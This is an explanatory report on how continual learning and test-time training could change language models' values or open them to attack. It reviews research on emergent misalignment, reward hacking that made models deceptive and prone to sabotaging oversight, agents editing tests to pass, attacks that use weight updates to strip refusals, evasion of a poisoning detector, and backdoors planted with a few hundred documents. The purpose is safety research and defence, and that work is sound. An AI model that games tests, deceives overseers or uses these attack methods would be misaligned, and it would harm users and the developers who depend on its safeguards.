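Steering can also limit the change during training. Chen and colleagues proposed adding the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The vector already pushes the model towards the bad examples, so training should move the weights less in that direction. Another method, CAFT, intervenes on a model's internal concepts during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut emergent misalignment about tenfold on two models with 24 and 32 billion weights. It needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the features.

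These tools may become less reliable on a system that keeps learning. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after a short fine-tuning run, which left most of the internal structure unchanged, and they warn that longer training might require other tools. After six months of updates, a direction that once represented dishonesty in CodeBot might represent something else, and the developer would have to extract a new direction for dishonesty.

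### The assistant axis

A persona vector tracks one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its assistant character overall. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction pointing from role-playing towards the ordinary assistant. In all three models, the largest difference among the roles lay in nearly this direction.

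Movement away from the assistant end of the axis correlates moderately with harmful behaviour. The researchers had Qwen3-32B play a role in its first answer and then made a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Answers near the assistant end very rarely led to compliance. Because the axis measures distance from the assistant rather than harm, an angel and a demon are about equally far along it, even though the demon did more harm.

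Models also drifted without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant end when discussing code or writing, but moved away from it when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

They limited this movement with activation capping, which changes the activations h only when they fall below a normal level τ on the axis v:

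h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the activations measure 3 along v, the formula adds 2 units of v to bring them up to 5. If they measure 7, it leaves them unchanged. On prompts that used a role to get harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the drift ended with the conversation. In a system that trained on its own conversations, the drift could become permanent. A developer could use the axis to spot such conversations and leave them out of training, or to cap the updated model's activations, but would first need to check that the axis still worked after the update.

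### How good data can hide the change

The simplest repair is to train on good examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent, but did less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

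Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of repair can be incomplete. They asked the usual test questions, then asked them again with a cue from the bad training data. For example, they told models trained on insecure code to answer the same questions about money, boredom or history inside a programming template.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With a cue from the bad data |
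|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users asked for legitimately | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Training on good data after the bad data worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless chats, only about one answer in 250 was misaligned, even with the cue. But a deployed system would learn from something closer to the mixture, since most of its users are honest and a few are not. Such a system could pass the usual tests and still behave like a different character when its work resembled the bad examples. CodeBot writes code nearly all the time, so its work would usually resemble them.

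The result in the last row also weakens one of the original controls. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code did not fully protect GPT-4.1, although GPT-4o showed almost no effect (0.3 percent) with the same cue.

### Learning from a job that nobody chose for its values

Researchers chose the bad data in all these experiments, but a deployed system might encounter similar data while working. Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue that this is one way continual learning could change a model's values in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong.

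Before release, a developer can choose the tasks a model trains on, remove those that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good character. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the sequence, describes learning in deployment as a further stage of training, aimed instead at doing well in whatever job the model has. Nobody selects that job for its effect on the model's values. The post compares this with people at work, where staff who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and salespeople often get better at manipulation. Jobs that last for weeks might also train a model to put results ahead of rules.

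The post gives the existing example of an agent that learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The experiment appears to come from *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which also simulates a teacher who wants friendly, patient comments on students' work. The teacher has not read the homework, so the teacher's reactions can improve the agent's tone but cannot show that a comment is wrong.

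Emergent misalignment makes this pathway plausible, but Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers on purpose, which few employers would do. Their study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, is closer to real work. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored zero on the main test of misalignment. If CodeBot were rewarded whenever its code passed the tests, it might discover that it could edit the tests. On this evidence, it would then be more likely to become dishonest than openly malicious. Ordinary data seems safer. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, the models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

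### Reflection that lasts

In the second pathway, an agent might think about its own goals, reach a conclusion and keep it, even without a bad reward. This is an argument about future systems and, unlike emergent misalignment, is not based on experiments.

The LessWrong post builds on researcher Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Ngo's main example is a person who starts from common-sense morality and becomes a utilitarian, valuing other moral rules mainly because they increase welfare. Such a change can lead someone to care about animals, but a wish to end suffering, taken to an extreme, could also seem to justify mass murder.

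The authors name several things that might start this kind of reflection:

- **Conflicting goals.** An agent that should be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it cannot be both, and might settle them by ranking one goal above the other for good.
- **The developer's own wishes.** Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that describes the character the company wants, says it hopes Claude will reflect on its core values and endorse them.
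- **Unfamiliar situations.** Where people have no settled preferences, an agent cannot simply follow them and has to work out what they would want.
- **A new picture of the world.** An agent that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness does not exist, and would then have to decide what to value instead.

An agent that learns continually could save its conclusions in its notes or weights and start from them next time. If it shares a memory with other agents, its conclusions could also spread to them.

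The paper reports that several other researchers disagree about how likely this is. One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. Another is that developers may build agents that do not question their instructions. The paper argues that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals, though it acknowledges that it is less obvious the habit would extend to their highest goals. It also suggests that some change of this kind would be desirable, and that good initial values might survive reflection.

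The main uncertainty is therefore whether an agent that often revises its plans will also revise its basic values. To test this, Subramani and colleagues suggest training a model to have conflicting goals in different contexts and studying how its goals shift. The two pathways might also combine. A system could learn a bad goal that appears only in certain work, as in the experiments with hidden misalignment, and later generalize it through reflection.

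### Can repeated character training hold a system in place?

The LessWrong post expresses cautious optimism that better character training, which teaches a model its intended personality and values, will make that character hard to override, even under heavy fine-tuning. For systems whose weights change in use, it suggests letting the model learn from its work during the day, then giving it a small amount of character training before it returns to service.

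*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a partial test by comparing models that learned about their intended character from the start of pretraining with models that did not. After further training on 60,000 examples of educational material about chemistry, every model scored lower on two tests of values, but the models that had learned about their character early still did best. This early learning did not clearly protect refusals. The attack success rate on a set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model.

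When the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original training into the chemistry material, the attack success rate returned to about 2 percent, and the values scores recovered most of what they had lost. This is encouraging, but it shows only that a small amount of repeated material preserved values and refusals through one round of harmless learning. The researchers added the safety examples during the update, not after it, and the chemistry material did not reward bad behaviour, whereas a job that rewards cheating would work against the character training every day.

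Wang and colleagues' repair with 120 examples suggests that a small amount of corrective training each day could be enough to undo the harm from that day's updates. The results with hidden misalignment suggest that the developer might not know whether the correction had worked. A better trial would alternate corrective training with training on a job that rewards some dishonesty, continue for hundreds of rounds, and test the model on questions that resemble that job as well as on ordinary ones.

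Repeated character training could also work against reflection by pulling an agent back from conclusions its developer never approved, including good ones. Anthropic, for example, says it hopes Claude will examine its values and keep what it learns. A developer with that goal would have to decide before each round of training which changes to allow.

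## What happens when a user's messages update the weights?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training data and could test the model before anyone used it. A system that uses test-time training updates its weights on what a user has just sent, then answers with weights that nobody has tested. The user may be a programmer working with an unfamiliar library, or someone who wants a harmful answer and hopes the update will make the model less likely to refuse.

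### Training between the question and the answer

Test-time training is an operator T that takes a model's weights θ and some data D, and returns new weights θ′:

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

λ covers settings such as the step size and the number of steps. T is usually a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and D can be the user's message, examples that came with it, or text the model generated.

Suppose a programmer pastes a page of documentation into CodeBot with a question about it. CodeBot takes two training steps on the page and answers with θ′. In the standard form of the method, it then restores θ, so the next question goes to the model that the evaluators tested. It could instead store the change in an adapter, train that adapter a little more on every message, and keep it until the programmer closes the session. Only the session adapter is continual learning in the strict sense, because an update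 discarded after one answer cannot affect later behaviour.

Developers have practical reasons to let a user's messages update the weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a model compresses the text it reads into its weights, which makes it 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens as a model that looks back over the whole text. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an adapter that lasted for one task. The agent's success rate rose by up to 5.0 points on simulated household tasks and 4.9 points on software repairs, but each run took 1.9 times as long.

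The same team found a fault that can occur without an attacker. An agent that gets stuck produces the same text repeatedly, trains on it, and becomes more likely to produce it again. Giving repeated phrases less weight in training reduced the problem. One version of the method trains on text from the agent's environment instead of the agent's own output. If CodeBot worked this way, it would learn from the files and web pages it opened, so the attacker might be someone other than the user.

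Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed the update rule behind the conversation attacks described below. The rule trains a LoRA adapter to predict the user's message better by lowering the message's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

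It is not obvious why learning to predict a question should improve the answer. Hu and colleagues' explanation relies on a dot product of gradients, like the one that predicts damage from fine-tuning. If x is a question and y its answer, one small step on x changes the log-probability of y by roughly

change in log P(y | x) ≈ η (∇log P(x) · ∇log P(y | x))

On Llama-3.1-8B, this dot product was zero or positive in 98.75 percent of 400 batches of questions and answers. The method's reported improvement on specialist subjects is at least 20 percent. But the same formula applies to a question about crop diseases and a request for a weapon, so updating on a harmful request may make a harmful answer more likely.

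### How much control does an attacker need?

Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that a few malicious inputs could change an adapting classifier's predictions on harmless ones. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) found these systems more robust when the attacker had realistic knowledge and access.

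Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, brought the question to language models. They used seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and restored the original weights after each answer. They tested three levels of influence over the training data:

- **Request only.** The model trains on the harmful request itself, in plain words, and then answers it.
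- **Examples.** The attacker also supplies five other harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of a compliant answer.
- **Target opening.** The attacker supplies the opening of a compliant answer to the very request the model is about to answer.

The table gives the highest ASR@10 that each model reached after one, two, five or ten steps of LoRA training.

| Model | No update | Request only | Examples | Target opening |
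|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma-7B | 10% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama3-8B | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama3-70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |

Training on the request alone raised the average ASR@10 from 4 to 17 percent. The 17 percent somewhat overstates the attack's effect because it averages the highest result for each model. If every model trains for the same number of steps, the average is between 6 and 13 percent, depending on the number of steps.

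The two largest models barely changed when trained only on the request. But Antonelli and colleagues reused training settings from smaller models instead of tuning them for these two, so a better-tuned update might do more damage. The results also depended on the test. On 48 requests about drugs, explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Qwen3-32B's ASR@10 rose from 10.4 to 25 percent (from 5 requests to 12), while Llama3-70B's stayed at about 2 percent.

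Once the attacker supplied examples, model size gave little protection. The examples contained only the first 10 to 20 tokens of each answer, with no harmful information. This fits the evidence that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, because a few training steps on compliant openings change those same tokens. Even when the examples came from one category of harm, such as cybercrime, ASR@10 on requests from other categories was above 85 percent in nearly all cases.

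Most of the effect came from the weight changes, not from the models copying the examples. Antonelli and colleagues tested this by placing the same five examples in the conversation without updating the weights. Five of the seven models refused every request, and the average ASR@10 was 10.9 percent, compared with 94.9 percent after five training steps.

No company yet sells test-time training as a dedicated service, so the researchers tried the attack through Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, reached an ASR@10 of 100 percent after ten training steps on the examples, and the attack cost less than $2. Training on the request alone had no effect in this test.

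### Broken answers that look harmful

More training did not always make the attacks stronger. On the weapons and drugs requests, Qwen3-8B's ASR@10 rose from 18.8 to 85.4 percent after one training step on the request alone, then fell to zero after five steps. One possible reason is that heavy training on a single short text can break a model. It may write a sentence agreeing to help, then repeat that sentence until it reaches the length limit.

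Such an answer gives the user nothing harmful, but it starts like a compliant one, so the language models that researchers use as judges can mislabel it as harmful. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 broken answers from their experiments, and their judge, Llama3-70B, labelled all 50 harmful. Adding them to a set of 300 answers that people had labelled cut the judge's accuracy from 91 to 78 percent. The size of the drop depends on how many broken answers the researchers added, so we can't use it to estimate how inflated an uncorrected attack success rate would be.

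They fixed this by adding a second check, which uses a language model to determine only whether an answer has real content. This removed all 50 errors. The ASRs above count an answer as a success only if it passes this check and the judge finds it harmful.

### Poisoning one conversation

If the weights are restored after each answer, an attacker has to do all the damage in one update, whereas with a session adapter the damage can build up over several updates. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated chat service that used Hu and colleagues' update rule. The attacker could only send messages, as any user can. They had no access to the training process and supplied no example answers.

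Each attack was a series of 12 messages that moved gradually from a harmless request to a harmful one. The service answered all 12 messages and trained the adapter on each one after answering it, except the last. Feng and colleagues wrote one series for each of 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, another public test set.

Gradual escalation already works on ordinary chatbots, because each message makes the next seem less extreme. A high success rate in a learning system would therefore be weak evidence that learning helped the attack. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers ran every series of messages twice with the same settings, once with updates on and once with updates off. In the table, ASR@1 is the share of behaviours for which a single answer succeeded when the model always chose its most likely next token.

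| Model | ASR@1, updates off → on | ASR@10, updates off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |

Turning updates on raised ASR@1 by 13.00 points and ASR@10 by 22.25 points on average. The two models that resisted attacks best with fixed weights had the largest relative increases, and their ASR@10 more than doubled.

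The matched design isolates the effect of turning learning on, which has two parts. Updates change the weights used to answer the final request. They also change the model's earlier answers, which remain in the conversation and may make compliance seem normal. Feng and colleagues separated these parts on Qwen3-8B by combining the conversation from one session with the weights from the other. Each cell gives ASR@1 followed by ASR@10.

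| Conversation before the final request | Original weights | Weights after 11 updates |
|---|---|---|
| From the session with updates off | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the session with updates on | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

With no conversation, the updated weights raised ASR@10 from 5 to 35 percent, so learning alone weakened the refusal. Within a full conversation, much of the rise came through the altered answers, since the conversation from the learning session raised ASR@10 by 13 points even with the original weights. Each percentage point is one behaviour, so the smaller gaps could be chance.

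Any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the researchers also tested whether the content of the messages mattered. In these tests, the model still received and answered the attack messages, but after each one it trained on a substitute text. For Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@10 was 51 percent after training on the attack messages themselves, 30 percent with harmless questions on the same topic, 26 percent with harmful messages about another topic, and 21 percent with unrelated harmless instructions. With updates off, it was 20 percent. The other models showed broadly similar results. Refusals weakened most when the text was both harmful and on the topic of the final request.

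The harmless texts probably did so little because 11 small adapter updates change a model far less than the full fine-tuning that broke refusals with 100 Alpaca examples. The attack also worked mainly on the requests it had prepared for. Without any conversation, Qwen3-8B's updated weights produced harmful answers to 8 percent of those requests but only 2.1 percent of requests from other sessions, compared with 1 percent for the original weights. By contrast, Antonelli and colleagues' examples led to harmful answers in nearly every category, probably because they taught the model to start complying, whereas Feng and colleagues' messages taught it only to predict a certain kind of request.

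### Detecting a poisoned update

Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for signs of this kind of training in the weights. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant reply, and measures the perplexity of every reply before and after an update. If D is the drop in perplexity for each pair, the detector calculates

d = mean(D) / standard deviation(D)

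and flags the update when d exceeds a threshold set separately for each model. A high score means that the update made compliance more likely across the whole set. The researchers tested the detector on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using the attack with five examples. On the half of the data they had not used to set the thresholds, it caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2 percent of harmless ones.

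Feng and colleagues then applied the detector to their attack on Qwen3-8B, comparing the weights at the start and end of each session. Of the 100 attack sessions, 73 succeeded, and the detector flagged none of them. Setting a new threshold from their own data did not help.

For example, suppose the private set has only three pairs. An update that lowers their perplexities by 4, 5 and 6 has an average drop of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so d is 5. An update that lowers them by 15, 0 and 0 has the same average drop, but its standard deviation is about 8.7, so d is only 0.58, below the threshold of 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. The session attack mainly affects one request, so it doesn't lower perplexity consistently across the set.

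Checking after every message worked no better. With the original threshold, the detector flagged 80 percent of attack sessions but also 81 percent of 400 ordinary sessions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With a threshold that kept false alarms low, it flagged no sessions.

The alternative is to inspect the messages before the model learns from them. Feng and colleagues passed each message through Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and ended the session at the first one it classified as unsafe. This update gate stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages.

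That result is much better, but it comes without a false-alarm rate, and a filter that flagged every conversation would also have stopped all 100 attacks. Ending the session would also protect a chatbot that doesn't learn, so the test does not show a benefit specific to learning. A provider could instead answer suspicious messages without training on them. The experiments with replacement texts suggest this would remove most of the added risk. The model would still be about as vulnerable as it is with updates off, which for Qwen2.5-7B means an ASR@10 of 69 percent.

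None of these tests included an attacker trying to evade the defence. Antonelli and colleagues acknowledge that someone who learned or guessed the private requests, or who designed the training to leave similar requests unaffected, could probably get past their detector. Feng and colleagues wrote all their messages in advance, so their attacker never rephrased a message to get it past Qwen3Guard or adjusted to the model's replies. A real attacker could do both, so the measured attack success rates may also be too low.

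They also repeated the matched comparison with two existing attacks that hide the harmful purpose behind analogies or innocent-looking questions, and the results are more encouraging for defenders. Such messages are the most likely to pass a filter, but updating the model on them gave the attacker no consistent advantage. With the analogies, ASR@10 changed by between −16 and +4 points, and with the innocent-looking questions no measure changed by more than 2.5 points. An attacker may therefore have to choose between messages that a filter can recognize and messages that teach the model little. Whether careful rewording could avoid that choice is still untested.

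### When the model rewards its own majority answer

Some systems learn at test time from a reward instead of from text. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct, so it can train on problems without supplied solutions. If 40 out of 64 attempts at a maths problem give 12 as the answer, those 40 get a reward of 1 and the other 24 get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

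Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when harmful requests get into the stream of problems. They used five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and added six harmful requests for every ten maths problems. Updates accumulated over hundreds of steps, with no reset between prompts.

They conclude that the method amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, making safe models safer and unsafe models more harmful. Their results support only the claim about safe models. Across five models and three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell in 13 of 15 cases and rose in one, from 82 to 94 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the same set of requests, the ASR for Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 74 percent to zero, even though that model had also complied with most of them at first.

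Khattar and colleagues explain these results better than the general claim does. Their system counted the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 48 of 64 answers comply but each ends in a different token, and the other 16 are refusals that end in the same token, refusal wins the vote. The method can therefore favour a less common behaviour if its answers end more uniformly.

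The added safety came with lower accuracy on maths problems. Test-time training on maths problems alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 22.0 to 31.5 percent, but with harmful requests in the stream it reached only 18 to 22 percent. In the logs, models reused stock phrases for unrelated problems. An attacker who failed to get harmful answers could still make the system less accurate.

Adding ordinary instructions weakened safety instead. After the researchers mixed in 50 of them, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 4 to 20 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and from 9 to 22 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 1 to 3 percent for Llama3-8B. The researchers suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to follow harmful ones too. Maths problems alone had little effect on safety in most cases.

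Khattar and colleagues also designed an attack for this kind of training that combined a harmful request with a maths problem in each prompt. It raised Llama3-8B's ASR from about 1 to 45 percent and cut its maths accuracy to 3.3 percent. But with harmful requests from a different source, the same model's ASR rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its starting level.

As a defence, they gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this stopped plain harmful requests from affecting safety or maths accuracy. It failed against the combined prompts, because a model that answered both parts still produced a number for the vote. The damage would also affect other users if a service trained one shared model this way, because the weights did not reset.

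## Can poisoned data plant lasting faults in a system that keeps learning?

An attacker who poisons a shared CodeBot might want it to lose an ability, such as spotting unsafe password checks, or to gain a backdoor that makes it write insecure code for one company. Researchers have made small image classifiers lose abilities and have planted backdoors in language models. How long such faults last depends largely on what the system learns afterwards.

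### What a data stream gives an attacker

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset usually gets one chance, because they have to place the poison before training starts and can't see its effect until the developer releases the model. If CodeBot trains every night, the attacker can try again every day. They can test today's CodeBot to see how much yesterday's poison changed it, then adjust the next batch. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) points out that attackers can fit each batch to the current state of a model that learns online, which can do more damage than poisoning a fixed dataset.

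Damage to old abilities is also harder to notice. Many continual learners keep no earlier training data, because storing it takes space and can compromise privacy. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the developer can then check only how well the model learned the new material. If CodeBot's developer has deleted last spring's examples of password checks, tonight's training might look successful even though it ruined that skill.

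When data arrives in a stream, one contributor can also dominate a single update. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that a supplier would struggle to corrupt a large share of a whole training set but might provide all the data for one small stage. Most standard defences are poorly suited to this situation because they look for a few odd examples among many clean ones. Attackers can also poison users' ratings or a system's stored notes, but the experiments below all involve poisoned training examples.

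### Attacks on earlier tasks

Han and colleagues attacked classifiers that learned five tasks in sequence from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifiers used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or synaptic intelligence (SI), two similar ways of protecting earlier learning. The attacker had a copy of the classifier after four tasks and the training data for all five. They could add only limited noise to the fifth task's images and left the labels correct.

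In one version of the test, each task scrambled the pixels in a different way. The attack cut accuracy on the first task from 90.3 to 60.1 percent with EWC and from 91.0 to 51.9 percent with SI. Random noise cut EWC's accuracy only to 86.6 percent. Both classifiers still scored about 96 percent on the fifth task, so a developer who checked only the new material would have missed the damage.

The attack did much less damage in a second version, where each task involved a different pair of digits. EWC's accuracy on the first task fell from 43.2 to 38.3 percent, and random noise alone lowered it to 41.3 percent. Even without the attack, EWC had mostly failed to preserve that task, so there was little accuracy left to lose.

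Liu and Ditzler tested attackers with less access. In their black-box setting, the attacker did not know the model's weights or design, but had some data from the task they wanted the model to forget and could alter 1 to 5 percent of the training data in two later tasks. The researchers compared label flipping, which inserts old images with wrong labels, with their own method, PACOL, which makes small changes to new images and keeps their labels correct. PACOL chooses the changes so that the new images' gradient resembles the gradient from mislabelled old ones, so training on them pushes the weights in a similar direction.

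The table shows accuracy on the first of five tasks when 3 percent of the later data was poisoned. The model used generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old examples for the model to train on.

| Images | No attack | PACOL, black-box | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST digits | 93.3% | 88.2% | 22.4% |
| MNIST digits in pairs | 87.1% | 65.5% | 8.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) in pairs | 71.0% | 61.6% | 20.1% |
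| Photos (CIFAR-10) in pairs | 78.3% | 76.2% | 71.9% |

Label flipping did far more damage than PACOL, but on digits it was easier to detect. At the highest detection budget tested, a simple distance-based filter caught 98.5 percent of the flipped examples and 7.8 percent of PACOL's examples. On photos, the same filter caught 10.3 percent of the flipped examples when it compared raw pixels and 57.6 percent when it compared the network's internal features. Both attacks were weakest on photos, the most realistic images in the study.

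Pawlak and colleagues gave the attacker the least access of all. The attacker supplied the data for one task and knew nothing about the model or the other tasks. It poisoned the data with ordinary image damage, such as blur, and kept the labels correct. The classifiers used Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains a model on new data while keeping its outputs close to those of its earlier version.

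On CIFAR-10, the researchers blurred one of the two classes in the third of five tasks. Final accuracy fell from 62.3 to 43.8 percent on the earlier tasks and from 63.9 to 50.2 percent on the later ones. When the model trained on all ten classes at once, the same blurred images did not harm the other classes, because the model saw clean examples of those classes throughout. Blurring a whole task lowered overall accuracy from 48.8 to 39.1 percent on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and from 41.3 to 29.7 percent on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images.

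When the researchers increased the protection against forgetting tenfold, the loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. The attack had a practical weakness, since blurring 80 percent of the images in the affected classes did much less harm than blurring all of them.

When the model also trained on a small store of 2,000 old images, it lost the poisoned task but kept its accuracy on the others. Pawlak and colleagues warn that this result depends on the stored images being clean, which a real developer could not assume. An attacker who can contribute repeatedly might poison the store as well.

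They also proposed saving the model before each task, checking afterwards for unusual changes in its internal activity, and restoring the saved copy if the check fails. With the best threshold, the check caught 85 percent of tasks in which every class was blurred and 70 percent of those in which half were. It also wrongly flagged about 2 percent of clean tasks. Poisoned tasks should be rare, so false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If 10 tasks in 1,000 were half-blurred, the check would catch 7 and wrongly flag about 22 clean ones, so three out of four rollbacks would discard what the model had learned from clean data.

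These results are weak evidence about language models. Liu and Ditzler's network for rotated digits had about 480,000 weights, compared with billions in a language model, and it learned each task almost from scratch. A language model starts with broad knowledge, and its tasks overlap much more than separate sets of digits, so later data may refresh earlier skills. The experiments also measured loss of accuracy, not whether a model stopped refusing requests. They do show that an attacker can damage an old ability using data about something else, and that the damage may not show up in results on the new task.

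### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

The best evidence on language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with random text, so that a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

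The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model, which has 600 million weights, and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which has 13 billion.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1 percent, a figure from one such study, the attacker would need 1,000 poisoned items in a dataset of a million and a million in a dataset of a billion. If 250 poisoned items are enough at any dataset size, the attacker needs only 0.025 percent of a million items, and the required share shrinks as the dataset grows. A developer therefore cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to make the poisoned items ineffective.

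Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. They fitted a formula to the results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 61 percent for a dataset of 1,000 and 49 percent for one of 100,000, so a hundred times more data lowers the rate by only about 12 points. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so we should not use this one to predict far outside the range they tested.

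Ordinary safety tests would have missed these backdoors. One Llama model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused all the harmful test requests without the trigger but complied with 96 percent of them when the trigger was present.

Poisoning CodeBot's nightly updates might take more than 250 bad items, because the number needed depends on how strongly each item changes the weights. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German on a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the step size. Online updates might use small steps and might train only an adapter.

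The order of the training data also matters. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to plant the backdoor but 20 were not, apparently because the earlier clean training had made it harder to learn. If the step size also shrank during training, poison at the end had much less effect. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether more complex ones, such as sabotaging code in certain projects, would need more examples.

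An attacker would also have to get the items into training, which is harder than sending them. CodeBot's developer could screen messages, remove near-duplicates and limit how much any one account contributes. But the attacker would not have to deliver all the items at once. In the 13-billion-weight model, poisoned documents were on average about a billion tokens of clean text apart, yet their effects still added up. If online updates accumulate in the same way, an attacker could spread 250 items over several months.

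### Do backdoors survive later learning?

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that backdoors can last. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the team fine-tuned a Claude model to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which made it insert vulnerabilities into code. Both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), backdoors planted during pretraining survived later safety training if they produced gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers.

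Souly and colleagues' results suggest that how long a backdoor lasts depends on what the model learns next. They planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate they describe as approximately logarithmic. At such a rate, if 100 clean steps removed 10 points of attack success, the next 10 points would take another 900 steps and the 10 after that another 9,000. The backdoor also faded faster or slower depending on how the researchers had mixed the poison into training, although every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first.

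Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger, which might have alerted a tester. Further clean training soon stopped these mistakes, but the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. If an attacker poisoned CodeBot early, months of clean updates could remove the most visible signs of the attack while the backdoor still worked.

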